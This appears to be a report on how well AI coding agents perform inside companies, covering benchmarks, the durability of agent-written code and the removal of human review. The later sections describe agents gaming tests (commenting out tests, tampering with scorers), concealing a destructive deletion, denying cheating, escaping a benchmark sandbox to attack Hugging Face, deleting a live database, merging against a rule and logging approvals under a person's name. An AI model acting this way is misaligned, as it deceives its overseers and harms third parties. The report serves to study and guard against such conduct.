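Impossible tasks could greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If a fifth of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. In that case, given OpenAI's October rates, agents would have finished 58% and 44% of the possible tasks in the two groups, and their 80% horizon on those tasks would be 44 minutes instead of 16. If a tenth were impossible, it would be 26 minutes. So impossible tasks could explain a factor of two or three, but not a factor of 33. They also can't be very common in every kind of work, because agents finished 79% of the monitoring tasks.

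### Benchmarks on private and very large codebases

Unlike most benchmark code, company code is private, so models can't have seen it in training. The data company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro, published in September 2025, partly to test whether this matters. The benchmark has 1,865 problems from 41 repositories. Its commercial set has 276 problems from 18 private start-up codebases, and its public set has 731 problems from open-source projects. Scale AI added written requirements so that models wouldn't fail because a problem was vaguely described. Tests decide whether each solution is correct.

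Scores fell on the private code. When the benchmark came out, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each solved about 23% of the public problems. On the commercial set, Opus 4.1 solved about 18% and GPT-5 about 15%. The commercial set has only 276 problems, so Opus 4.1's five-point drop could be due to chance, but GPT-5's eight-point drop is unlikely to be.

The commercial problems come from different companies, use different tools and may be harder, so privacy may not be the cause of the lower success rates. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does in OpenAI's October results, the two drops are equivalent to dividing the time horizon by about 1.6 for Opus 4.1 and 2.3 for GPT-5. These reductions are noticeable but much smaller than the gap between METR's horizons and OpenAI's.

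Both models are more than a year old, and later models have more than doubled the best launch score on the public set. The launch results are therefore a poor guide to how many problems current agents would solve, but they remain useful for comparing the same model's performance on public and private code.

LoCoBench-Agent, which Salesforce's AI researchers released in November 2025, instead tests how well agents handle projects of different sizes. In its 8,000 scenarios, which cover ten programming languages, agents use tools to explore and change projects of 10,000 to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read). It uses nine measures, rather than a single pass or fail, to score how well an agent understands the project and how efficiently it works.

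Agents continued to perform well as the projects grew. Like Rakuten's successful run on a very large library, this suggests that size alone is not the main obstacle. Agents that explored more thoroughly understood the code better but took longer and used more resources.

However, language models generated the projects, which therefore lack the forgotten decisions and half-finished migrations that build up in a company's code. A million tokens is also only about 100,000 lines of code, while Stripe has hundreds of millions. Neither benchmark tests private code at that scale, so the companies' own records are better evidence of how agents perform on it.

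### Why agents succeed less often at work

Part of the gap may come from whose time is measured. METR uses the time skilled newcomers to the code take, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, while OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task it rates at two hours could take one of METR's testers six. That threefold difference is only illustrative, but it would reduce the gap at a 50% success rate from a factor of 5–12 to about 2–4.

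Missing context is the most common explanation for the rest, since a company's tickets often leave out information that METR's instructions include. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that Claude did more work per instruction when the user had more expertise in the subject. Expert users probably supply facts that the agent would otherwise lack, though they may also choose more suitable tasks.

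OpenAI's experience shows that agents can sometimes handle problems that depend on private knowledge. Staff report that agents are excellent at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems, which no model could learn about from public code. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Agents seem to cope when the missing information is in code, logs or error messages that they can read, but they can't look up a decision that two engineers made in conversation.

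Unclear requests cause a different kind of failure, because the person may not yet know what they want. In a typical Claude Code session, people make most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. If a researcher changes the goal after seeing the first result, OpenAI's measure may count this as an intervention even though the agent did what it was asked. The agent would have to ask better questions before starting, because more context would not help. Answering those questions is also a form of human help.

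People at work also apply stricter standards than a benchmark's tests do. The complaints about slop suggest that a researcher can reject code that runs correctly because it is bloated or hard to maintain. METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole.

Counting only tasks completed without any human intervention can penalise good behaviour. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Most companies would want an agent to ask, but if the engineer's answer counts as an intervention, the task is not counted as an unaided success.

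Finally, some work is harder for agents than its length suggests. An agent that monitors a training run has to read measurements and notice when something looks wrong. Inference code has to be correct and fast on many machines at once, and some faults appear only under real traffic. OpenAI's 79% and 25% success rates come from the same months and broadly the same models, so differences between models can't explain most of the gap. The inference tasks may have been longer, or reviewers may have judged them more strictly.

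These causes overlap, and no published experiment separates them. A rough calculation shows that together they could explain the factor of five to 12. If people who know the code work three times as fast as newcomers, and private code halves the horizon, as it roughly did for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Pro, the two together explain a factor of six. If a tenth of the delegated tasks were also impossible, the factor would rise to about eight.

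The causes would need different remedies. Writing down what a company's engineers know and giving agents access to its logs could raise success rates with today's models. Better models may be the only remedy for work that is hard in itself. If a company's failures come mostly from vague tickets, models with longer time horizons will help it less than METR's chart suggests.

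## What happens to agent-written code after it is merged

In a March study, METR (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests of the open-source benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Tests like these, and most success rates inside companies, measure a change on the day the agent finishes it. But later changes build on that code, so a change that passes today can cause a failure months later. Studies of merged code disagree about whether agents' code holds up worse than people's. The most carefully checked comparison found that agents' code needs a direct fix about 1.6 times as often. Experiments suggest that most of the lasting damage comes from failures that nobody notices when the change is merged.

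### Why maintainers rejected changes that passed the tests

METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and METR did not tell the maintainers where each one came from.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR scored each model relative to that rate, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were a third to a half of the test pass rates.

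The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not fix the issue or contained bugs, and others broke unrelated code. The least serious reason was poor quality, such as code that was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but more of its passing changes also failed to do what the issue asked. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models. A company that no longer reads its agents' code might accept poor style, but a change that doesn't fix the problem would still be a failure.

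Part of the rejection rate is a matter of taste. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to mergeable, yet they rejected a third of them. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, so METR does not claim that the models could not pass review. OpenAI has pointed out that tests taken from a pull request can also be too strict, because they may check for one particular solution, but METR found valid changes that failed the tests on only one of 27 issues.

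Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon on these issues was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but eight minutes when it meant meeting the maintainers' standards. That gap is about as large as the one between METR's horizons and OpenAI's internal results, so stricter human judgment could explain much of the shortfall inside OpenAI. Both horizons are rough estimates because the issues cover a narrow range of lengths.

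The evidence is less clear on whether models are getting better at satisfying maintainers. Their scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their scores on the tests, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that led the field at release. One commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a discussion of METR's results, objected that they leave out the jump in quality many people noticed with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

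A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, comes from Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, and uses merge criteria that more than 20 open-source maintainers helped write. According to Hyrax (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 led on the benchmark's hardest subset in June with 13.4%. Those tasks are probably much harder than METR's, where the human fix changed 17 lines on average, so the score doesn't show how a recent model would do in METR's study.

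### Reverts, security flaws and upkeep over 90 days

A real merge isn't strong evidence of quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that the best predictor of a merge was how agents' earlier pull requests had fared in the same repository. The tests and measurements that came with a fix made no detectable difference to whether it was merged. Researchers have therefore begun to follow the code after it is merged.

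Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, collected 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Five commercial agents had opened 33,596 of them, and people had opened the other 4,027. Kraishan followed the merged ones for 90 days and looked for commits whose messages indicated that someone had undone a change.

| Author | Merged changes followed | Reverted within 90 days | Odds relative to humans |
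|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| Humans | about 3,000 | 11.5% | 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 |

Only Codex's and Devin's rates differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain. On this measure, the choice of agent matters more than whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

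Two problems could distort these rates. First, Kraishan searched the history of the file that each pull request had changed most, so a commit that undid somebody else's change to that file could count as a revert of the pull request. This would raise the measured revert rate for frequently edited files, whoever wrote the code. Second, the human changes all came from 810 repositories, but about 70% of the agents' pull requests came from other repositories, so Codex's low rate may partly reflect the projects that used it.

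Kraishan searched the added lines for patterns that suggest security risks, such as passwords written into the code, though a match is not a confirmed flaw. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans. Per line of code, the differences between agents and humans were negligible.

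Kraishan measured upkeep as the number of later commits to the most-changed file per 100 lines in the original pull request. No agent's code clearly needed more upkeep than human code, and Claude Code's needed much less, with a median of 0.5 commits per 100 lines against 5.3 for humans. Differences in pull request size could explain nearly all of that gap. If a 495-line pull request and a 52-line one each drew the same number of later commits, the larger one would appear to need about a tenth of the upkeep.

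### Three studies that disagree

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Later commits changed or deleted agents' lines at about the same rate as human lines. But corrective commits, mostly bug fixes, changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. A security scanner also gave 51% more high-severity warnings per line for agents' code, which conflicts with Kraishan's finding of no meaningful difference per line.

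In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) counted only later pull requests that fixed the agent's specific change. They first looked for fixes that touched the same file within 30 days and found one after 22.9% of agents' merged changes. They then had a language model check whether each fix repaired the agent's change, which left only 4.5% of the changes with a fix. The model agreed with a human about as well as two humans agreed with each other. Most later fixes to the same file therefore did not directly repair the agent's change, though some were related to it. This is a further reason to distrust measures based on a file's later history.

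Over the same period, 3.68% of agents' changes and 2.34% of human changes needed a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for human changes, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 2.39. Codex had the highest fix rate of the five agents, at 5.5%, but the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study, which used the same public dataset. Projects may tend to repair Codex's changes instead of undoing them, or the two rates may measure different things.

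*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reported more favourable results. It compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 repositories. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the human ones. Over the whole period, 181 commits fixed bugs in the agents' files, compared with 284 in the human ones.

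| Study | What it counted | Agents compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Reverts within 90 days | Half the odds for Codex, 1.3 times for Devin, no clear difference for the rest |
| Xia and Miller | Changes to each line over up to 13 months | Similar overall, 49% higher rate of corrections |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fixes within 30 days | 1.62 times the odds |
| Sawada and colleagues | Commits to each new file over at least six months | Fewer commits and fewer bug fixes |

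Code that is rarely changed isn't necessarily good. Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may leave a file alone because they find it hard to understand or because nobody uses it. Verified fixes are better evidence of code quality, since each one means someone found and repaired a fault, but they don't account for faults that nobody has found yet.

### How the choice of measure decides the verdict

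*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, November 2026) tested how much such choices matter. It followed 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories, and compared in 88 different ways how soon agent and human lines changed. Half of these comparisons were for Devin and half for the other agents together.

The results for Devin depended on the method. Twenty-two of the analyses compared its lines with human lines from all the repositories. When the researchers treated every line as an independent observation, 15 of the 22 showed that Devin's lines changed sooner. But a single commit can change hundreds of lines in one repository, so a million lines may provide much less evidence than a million independent observations would. When the researchers accounted for this, only three of the 22 still showed Devin's lines changing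 sooner, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random, and one showed them lasting longer. When they compared Devin only with humans in the same repositories, no analysis showed a difference.

A single large contribution can also reverse the result. One pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and few of those lines changed later. Devin's lines were about 10% less likely than human lines to change at any given moment when every line counts equally, but 19% more likely when every pull request counts equally.

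The other agents' code tended to last longer than human code, mostly because of Copilot. The choice of method changed the size of this difference but almost never its direction. The group's earlier study, *Will It Survive?* (2026), had found that Codex's code lasted longer than human code, but in the new analysis only Copilot's result was clear.

Rahman and colleagues also applied the other studies' methods to their own data. With Xia and Miller's method, agents' code received 32% less corrective work than human code when keyword rules classified the commits, and 37% more when language models did. Neither result was statistically significant. The differences in upkeep that Kraishan found disappeared when Rahman and colleagues compared code within the same repository. They did not recalculate Kraishan's revert rates, and they could not test the 1.62 figure because their data do not identify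 verified fixes.

The claim that agents' code needs more bug fixes rests mainly on two studies, and the result of one depends on how it classified commits. But the November paper does not show that agents' code is as good as people's. Only 31 repositories contained both Devin and human code, too few to detect a difference unless Devin's lines changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

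In 2025, agents often fixed their own mistakes but were far from maintaining the studied projects unattended. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to its changes, while Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code. Both findings can be true because most later work on a piece of code extends or reorganises it rather than fixing a fault.

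### Building on an agent's own changes

Experiments avoid many of these problems because researchers control who wrote the earlier code. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built a benchmark called SWE-Maintain from the histories of 50 Python projects. It has 100 episodes, each with three real changes in their original order.

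An agent attempts the second and third tasks of each episode twice, once starting from the code that the project's developers had written by that point and once from the code that it produced itself in the earlier tasks. Everything else is the same, so any difference in success comes from the starting code. Hidden tests check each task, and the researchers confirmed that the developers' own changes, applied in sequence, pass all of these tests except a few that a later change made obsolete.

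Pan and colleagues ran five coding systems with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. It was 14 points when the code also had to keep passing the earlier tests. No combination of system and model completed all three tasks in more than 24% of episodes.

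The table shows how often an attempt ended with the new test and all the earlier ones passing.

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes every earlier test | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

### Poor code or failures carried forward

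Nearly all of the disadvantage of starting from agent-written code came from cases where that code already failed an earlier test. The 1.9% partly reflects the scoring, because the agent had to repair a fault that nobody had told it about. But agents were also 7.6 percentage points less likely to solve the new task in these cases, so the old faults interfered with new work too. When the agent-written code passed every earlier test, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code.

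In one episode, Claude Code had to add a function that reads a patch from text. Its version dropped the line endings and failed the hidden tests. When the next task required making another part of the library accept text, the agent reused the faulty logic from its first change and failed again. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found a drawback to agent-written code even when it passed its tests. They removed the bodies of some functions from a project and had an agent write them again. They kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests and did not already solve the next issue. An agent then attempted that issue once from the rewritten code and once from the human original.

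In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents succeeded less often on the agent-written code, by up to 13.1 points. Standard complexity measures mostly did not explain the failures. The clearest warning signs were small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors, which existing tests had not caught.

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For code that passed every earlier test, Pan and colleagues estimated that agents solved the new task 1.4 points less often, with an interval that includes losses of up to 4.0 points. Patel and colleagues found an average loss of 4.05 points on bug fixes. They found larger losses of 6.3 points on new features and 8.2 points on refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

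The tasks in SWE-Maintain were also smaller, with a typical change of 17 lines and a typical project of fewer than 2,000 lines. About a quarter of the later tasks did not depend on the earlier ones, whereas in the other experiment the second task always depended on the code that the agent had just written. In small projects, failures carried forward from earlier tasks therefore seem to be a larger problem than poor code, but the harm from poor code probably grows with the size of the change.

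The two problems need different remedies. If a test already covers the earlier behaviour, running it after every change catches the failure while it is still easy to repair. To catch a subtle change in error handling that no test covers, someone has to write a better test or read the code.

### How far the findings apply to company code

None of these studies used private company code, and Kraishan warns, as do Xia and Miller, that the results may not apply to it. Most of the merged code also dates from the first seven months of 2025, before the improvement in agents that Karpathy described in December. The revert and fix rates are therefore probably out of date, but the comparisons between ways of measuring are likely to stay valid for longer.

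Companies have some advantages over these projects. The engineer who gives an agent a task usually knows the code and will have to work with the result. People at most companies also review most agent-written changes, whereas 61.4% of agents' pull requests in open-source projects had no recorded human review, according to a study that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines changed sooner, relative to human lines, in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. The difference was about 6% for every ten-point rise in that share. This is weak evidence because the result was barely significant, and all the project characteristics they tested explained only 6% of the variation.

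Agents in SWE-Maintain work under harsher conditions than in a normal company process, because they never see the hidden tests and the next task starts from their code even if it fails those tests. At Stripe, a change that broke existing behaviour would often fail one of the company's three million tests before it merged. But a new feature may have no tests except those the agent writes, and these can contain the same misunderstanding as the code. If a company stopped reviewing such changes without adding another check, its agents would be working under much the same conditions as those in SWE-Maintain.

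Studies like these would also miss cases where a change in one repository, such as an update to a shared library, breaks code in another, because the researchers followed each repository separately.

If every verified fix marks a faulty change, both agents and people in the open-source study exceeded a limit of one faulty change in 100. Comparing agents with the company's own engineers is therefore a more realistic test than a fixed limit. At the open-source rates, about 48 of Stripe's 1,300 weekly agent-written changes would need a fix within a month, compared with about 30 if people had written them.

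## Removing the human reviewer: what automatic checks catch and miss

When nobody reads an agent's changes, a company has to rely on tests, automated reviewers and monitoring to stop the faulty ones. How many get through depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and what share of them the checks catch. If an agent makes 1,000 changes a week, 5% are faulty and the checks catch 80% of those, ten faulty changes a week reach production. That number would rise to 30 if half the faulty changes came from the agent gaming the tests and the checks caught none of those. Some teams already merge code that nobody has read, but the fullest first-hand account of such a team, from OpenAI, doesn't include a fault rate.

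### How many faults escape

The number of escaped faults is

escaped faults = changes × fault rate × (1 − catch rate)

In the example, 50 of the 1,000 changes are faulty. The checks stop 40 and miss 10, or one change in 100. That rate just meets the limit for routine work but is ten times the limit for code that handles money or personal data.

To cut escaped faults from ten to two, the company needs either an agent with a 1% fault rate or checks that catch 96% of faults. Both are fivefold improvements; the checks would miss one fault in 25 instead of one in five. A fault rate of 2.2% combined with a catch rate of 91% would also be enough.

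Adding a second check is often easier than perfecting the first. If each check catches 80% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. A human reviewer is a second check after the automatic tests. Suppose ten faulty changes a week pass the tests and reviewers catch half of them. Removing the reviewers would then raise the number of missed faults from five a week to ten. A company can calculate this effect for itself only if it records which faults its reviewers found that its tests missed.

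### Why the two rates are not independent

The formula predicts well only if the catch rate stays the same when the agent changes, and often it won't. Suppose 40 of the 50 faults are obvious and the tests catch them all, while the other ten are subtle and the tests catch none. A better model that makes 30 fewer obvious mistakes leaves 20 faults, cutting the fault rate from 5% to 2%. With the old catch rate of 80%, the formula predicts that four will escape. But all ten subtle faults still escape, so the catch rate has fallen to 50% even though the tests haven't changed.

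Reward hacking is a bigger problem for this calculation. If 25 of the 50 faults are hacks that pass every test, all 25 escape. The tests still miss a fifth of the other 25, so 30 faults escape in total and the real catch rate is 40%. Better tests of the same kind barely help, because even if they caught 96% of the ordinary faults, 26 faults would still escape. The company would have to make the agent cheat less or add a check that the agent cannot game.

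An automated reviewer is a weaker second check if it runs on the same model as the agent. Aktagon's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) warns that subtle failures are harder to catch when the builder and the inspector have the same blind spots. If the first check misses ten faults a week, a second check that catches 80% of them lets two through, while one that catches only 20% lets eight through.

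Retries can also raise the number of faulty changes that pass the checks. When the checks reject 40 faulty changes, the agent usually gets another attempt at them. Suppose it can't do any of those 40 tasks, and each new attempt has the same 20% chance of passing anyway. Eight would pass on the next attempt, and about 36 within ten. This is a worst case, because real retries often fix the fault, but passing on the tenth attempt is still weaker evidence that a change works than passing on the first. Stripe allows its agents at most two test runs, though for reasons of cost and speed. By contrast, InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

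### How often agents cheat

Cheating rates vary widely between models. In December 2026, the safety-testing firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. For reward hacking, the tracker covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines these figures with those in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

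| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

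The 25 hacks in the worked example are 2.5% of all changes, a rate between those of GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2. A company's choice of model could therefore matter more than anything it does to its tests. But the rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, or 12 to 78 hacks in 1,000 changes.

Multiplying these rates by a company's own volume of work would also give an unreliable estimate of how often agents would cheat there. The scenarios come from 11 test environments, none of them a company's private codebase, and a routine library upgrade may offer little opportunity to cheat. The tests also don't cover ordinary mistakes or measure whether a company's checks would have caught the cheating. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would average 4%, but a company whose work resembled that scenario would see a much higher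 rate. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't train on them, and it pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Cheating may be a bigger problem on longer tasks. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of a METR report, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. If that is right, counting the long tasks that passed their tests overstates how many the agents completed without cheating.

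Cheating is also hard to find afterwards. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable at it. The benchmark therefore plants shortcuts in coding tasks, so that a program can record whenever an agent takes one. A company could do the same with a small share of its tickets to measure how often its agents cheat on its own code, but this would not show how often they use shortcuts that nobody planted.

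### From full human review to none

Companies that run agents at scale differ in how much of the code people still read. Stripe is at the cautious end, with people reviewing all of the roughly 1,300 pull requests its agents produce each week. The agents work on isolated machines, and a security framework stops them from using their tools destructively. Stripe has not said how many faults its reviewers find.

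Spotify uses an agent called Honk mainly to migrate thousands of software components to new versions of shared libraries. Older scripts could handle about 70% of the components, and Honk handles the harder remainder. Honk took three months to reach 1,000 merged pull requests, but by March 2026 it was merging that many every ten days, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), an account of a talk by two Spotify engineers.

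For Spotify, the worst outcome is a change that passes its automated build and tests but does the wrong thing, because such changes are hard to spot across thousands of components. Early versions of the agent produced some of these by taking shortcuts, such as commenting out failing tests or switching to an older version of Java. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes the company's defences at the time. The agent had to call a verification tool before it could open a pull request, but wasn't told what the tool checked. A language model then compared the change with the original instructions. It vetoed about a quarter of sessions, usually because the agent had done something nobody had asked for, and the agent corrected itself in half of those cases.

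So one session in eight ended with a veto that the agent could not get past. Spotify had not yet tested the judge and didn't know how many of its vetoes were right, so this figure is not a catch rate. Spotify later removed the judge. Its engineers said at the talk that the judge had blocked valid changes and that, as models improved, verification steps in the prompt were enough. Spotify has also relaxed human review, which had become the bottleneck. Engineers who run a migration can now approve its pull requests themselves, and the company was considering merging documentation changes automatically.

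Meta goes further and merges some code changes without human review. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes RADAR, which automatically merges low-risk changes once they have passed safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. People still review the risky ones. GreenLight, an open-source system modelled on RADAR, lets an AI reviewer approve changes from the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The Claude Code team makes a similar distinction between the core of its product and the outer layers. By October 2026 Claude wrote about 90% of that team's code, and the team said that nobody had a complete picture of the codebase.

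All of these arrangements depend on sorting changes by risk before anyone reads them. If 2% of the changes that a system labels low-risk could lose data, those changes get less scrutiny than they need. The sorting has its own error rate, which a company also has to measure.

An OpenAI team made all human review optional. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes how the team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and banned hand-written code. Five months later, the agent Codex had written about a million lines of code, including the tests and internal tools. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or about 70 a week. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product, and outside testers had an early version.

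Codex reviews its own change, has other agents review it, and repeats this until they all approve. It often merges the result itself. It can start a private copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser and read its logs, so it can test behaviour as well as code. Custom checks enforce a strict architecture, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the problem. The team lets few checks block a merge and often reruns flaky tests later. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can review, mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up too much work. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that makes few changes.

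This is the best evidence that a real product can run on code that people aren't required to read. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. But the software "ships, deploys, breaks, and gets fixed", and the account omits how often it broke. Even zero faults in the 1,500 changes would only have shown a fault rate below about 1 in 500. The users were mostly colleagues, who are more forgiving than paying customers, and the codebase had none of the old dependencies that make company software difficult.

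Code quality also declined when nobody monitored it. Codex copied patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the results. They then wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents look for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person could review in under a minute. Lopopolo does not know how well the architecture of such a system will hold up over several years.

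StrongDM, a security software company, forbids people on its AI team from writing or reviewing code, according to McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026). Willison (2026) calls this the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, a term from the writer Dan Shapiro. McCarthy also suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use has room for improvement.

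People at StrongDM write down what the software should do, the scenarios it has to handle and its constraints. Agents then write the code and run it through those scenarios, using working copies of outside services such as Slack and Okta. The team runs thousands of scenarios an hour, according to Aktagon. The scenarios are often stored outside the codebase, like the data researchers hold back when they train a model, according to a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026). Agents can't see scenarios stored this way, so they can't tailor their code to pass them.

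Hidden scenarios address the weakest point in the arithmetic above. If they caught 80% of the hacks that pass ordinary tests, the 30 escaped faults would fall back to ten. But hidden scenarios also suffer from shared blind spots, because agents build the copies of outside services too. If an agent misunderstands how Okta works, its copy may be wrong in the same way as the code, and the test will pass. The blogger at jmason.ie also worries about how much poor code could end up in a security product.

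### Damage to live systems

The most serious documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had permission to attempt hacking exercises alone in a closed environment, but the agents were not effectively isolated from one another or from the outside world. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them reached a shared message board, and 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

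The attack lasted several days. METR has not given a total cost, but its own investigation used about $400,000 worth of model access. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Reward hacking can therefore harm people who have nothing to do with the task, as well as let bad code through. But these agents were doing hacking exercises under unusual conditions, and the case doesn't show how often an agent working on an ordinary ticket would do anything similar.

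In the Replit case of 2025, the agent deleted the company's live database. It evidently had permission to change the database, and a written instruction was the only safeguard. Isolated machines like Stripe's would have prevented the deletion.

A smaller case shows that agents can break a written rule when nothing enforces it. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes a software project called Whelk in which agents wrote most of the commits. A rule in a file barred them from merging changes, but they still had permission to do so on the server, and on 24 September 2026 one agent made a single merge that no person had approved. Four days later Grazier removed the permission, and no agent has merged anything since. Another written rule, against putting comments in the code, still had no technical enforcement, and agents had added about 1,200 comments in seven weeks.

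In all three cases, the agent could do something its instructions or role ruled out. Code review would have made no difference at Hugging Face or Replit, because the agents acted directly instead of proposing a change. So a company that reviews every pull request still needs to limit what its agents can access.

Nobody knows how common such incidents are. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and some form of deception. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports from public posts. A language model classified 622 of them as destructive actions and 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and people rarely post about sessions that went well. Neither collection counts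 those sessions, so neither can be used to calculate a rate.

### Rules, audits and liability

Some reasons to keep a human reviewer don't depend on how often agents make mistakes. If a company's own rules or its customers' contracts require a second person to approve every change, merging an unreviewed change is a violation even if the code has no bugs. These requirements guard against dishonest or careless people as well as bugs. An agent with a low error rate doesn't remove that risk, because the person who writes its instructions could be dishonest.

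An approval is only useful to an auditor if the record shows who gave it. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026) reports on a paper in which Adam Manji, technical lead at the financial technology start-up Bashi AI, audited approvals made under his own name. During a period when every merge needed a second person, 71 of 263 merges had no approval except one that a coding agent had filed through Manji's account. GitHub recorded those approvals as his.

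Manji couldn't reconstruct which approvals he had decided himself either, because he had kept no record. GitHub prevents its own Copilot agent from doing this, but it can't recognise another company's agent that logs in as a person. The remedy is to give each agent a separate identity and no access to the settings that protect the codebase. An auditor could then at least see which changes no person had approved.

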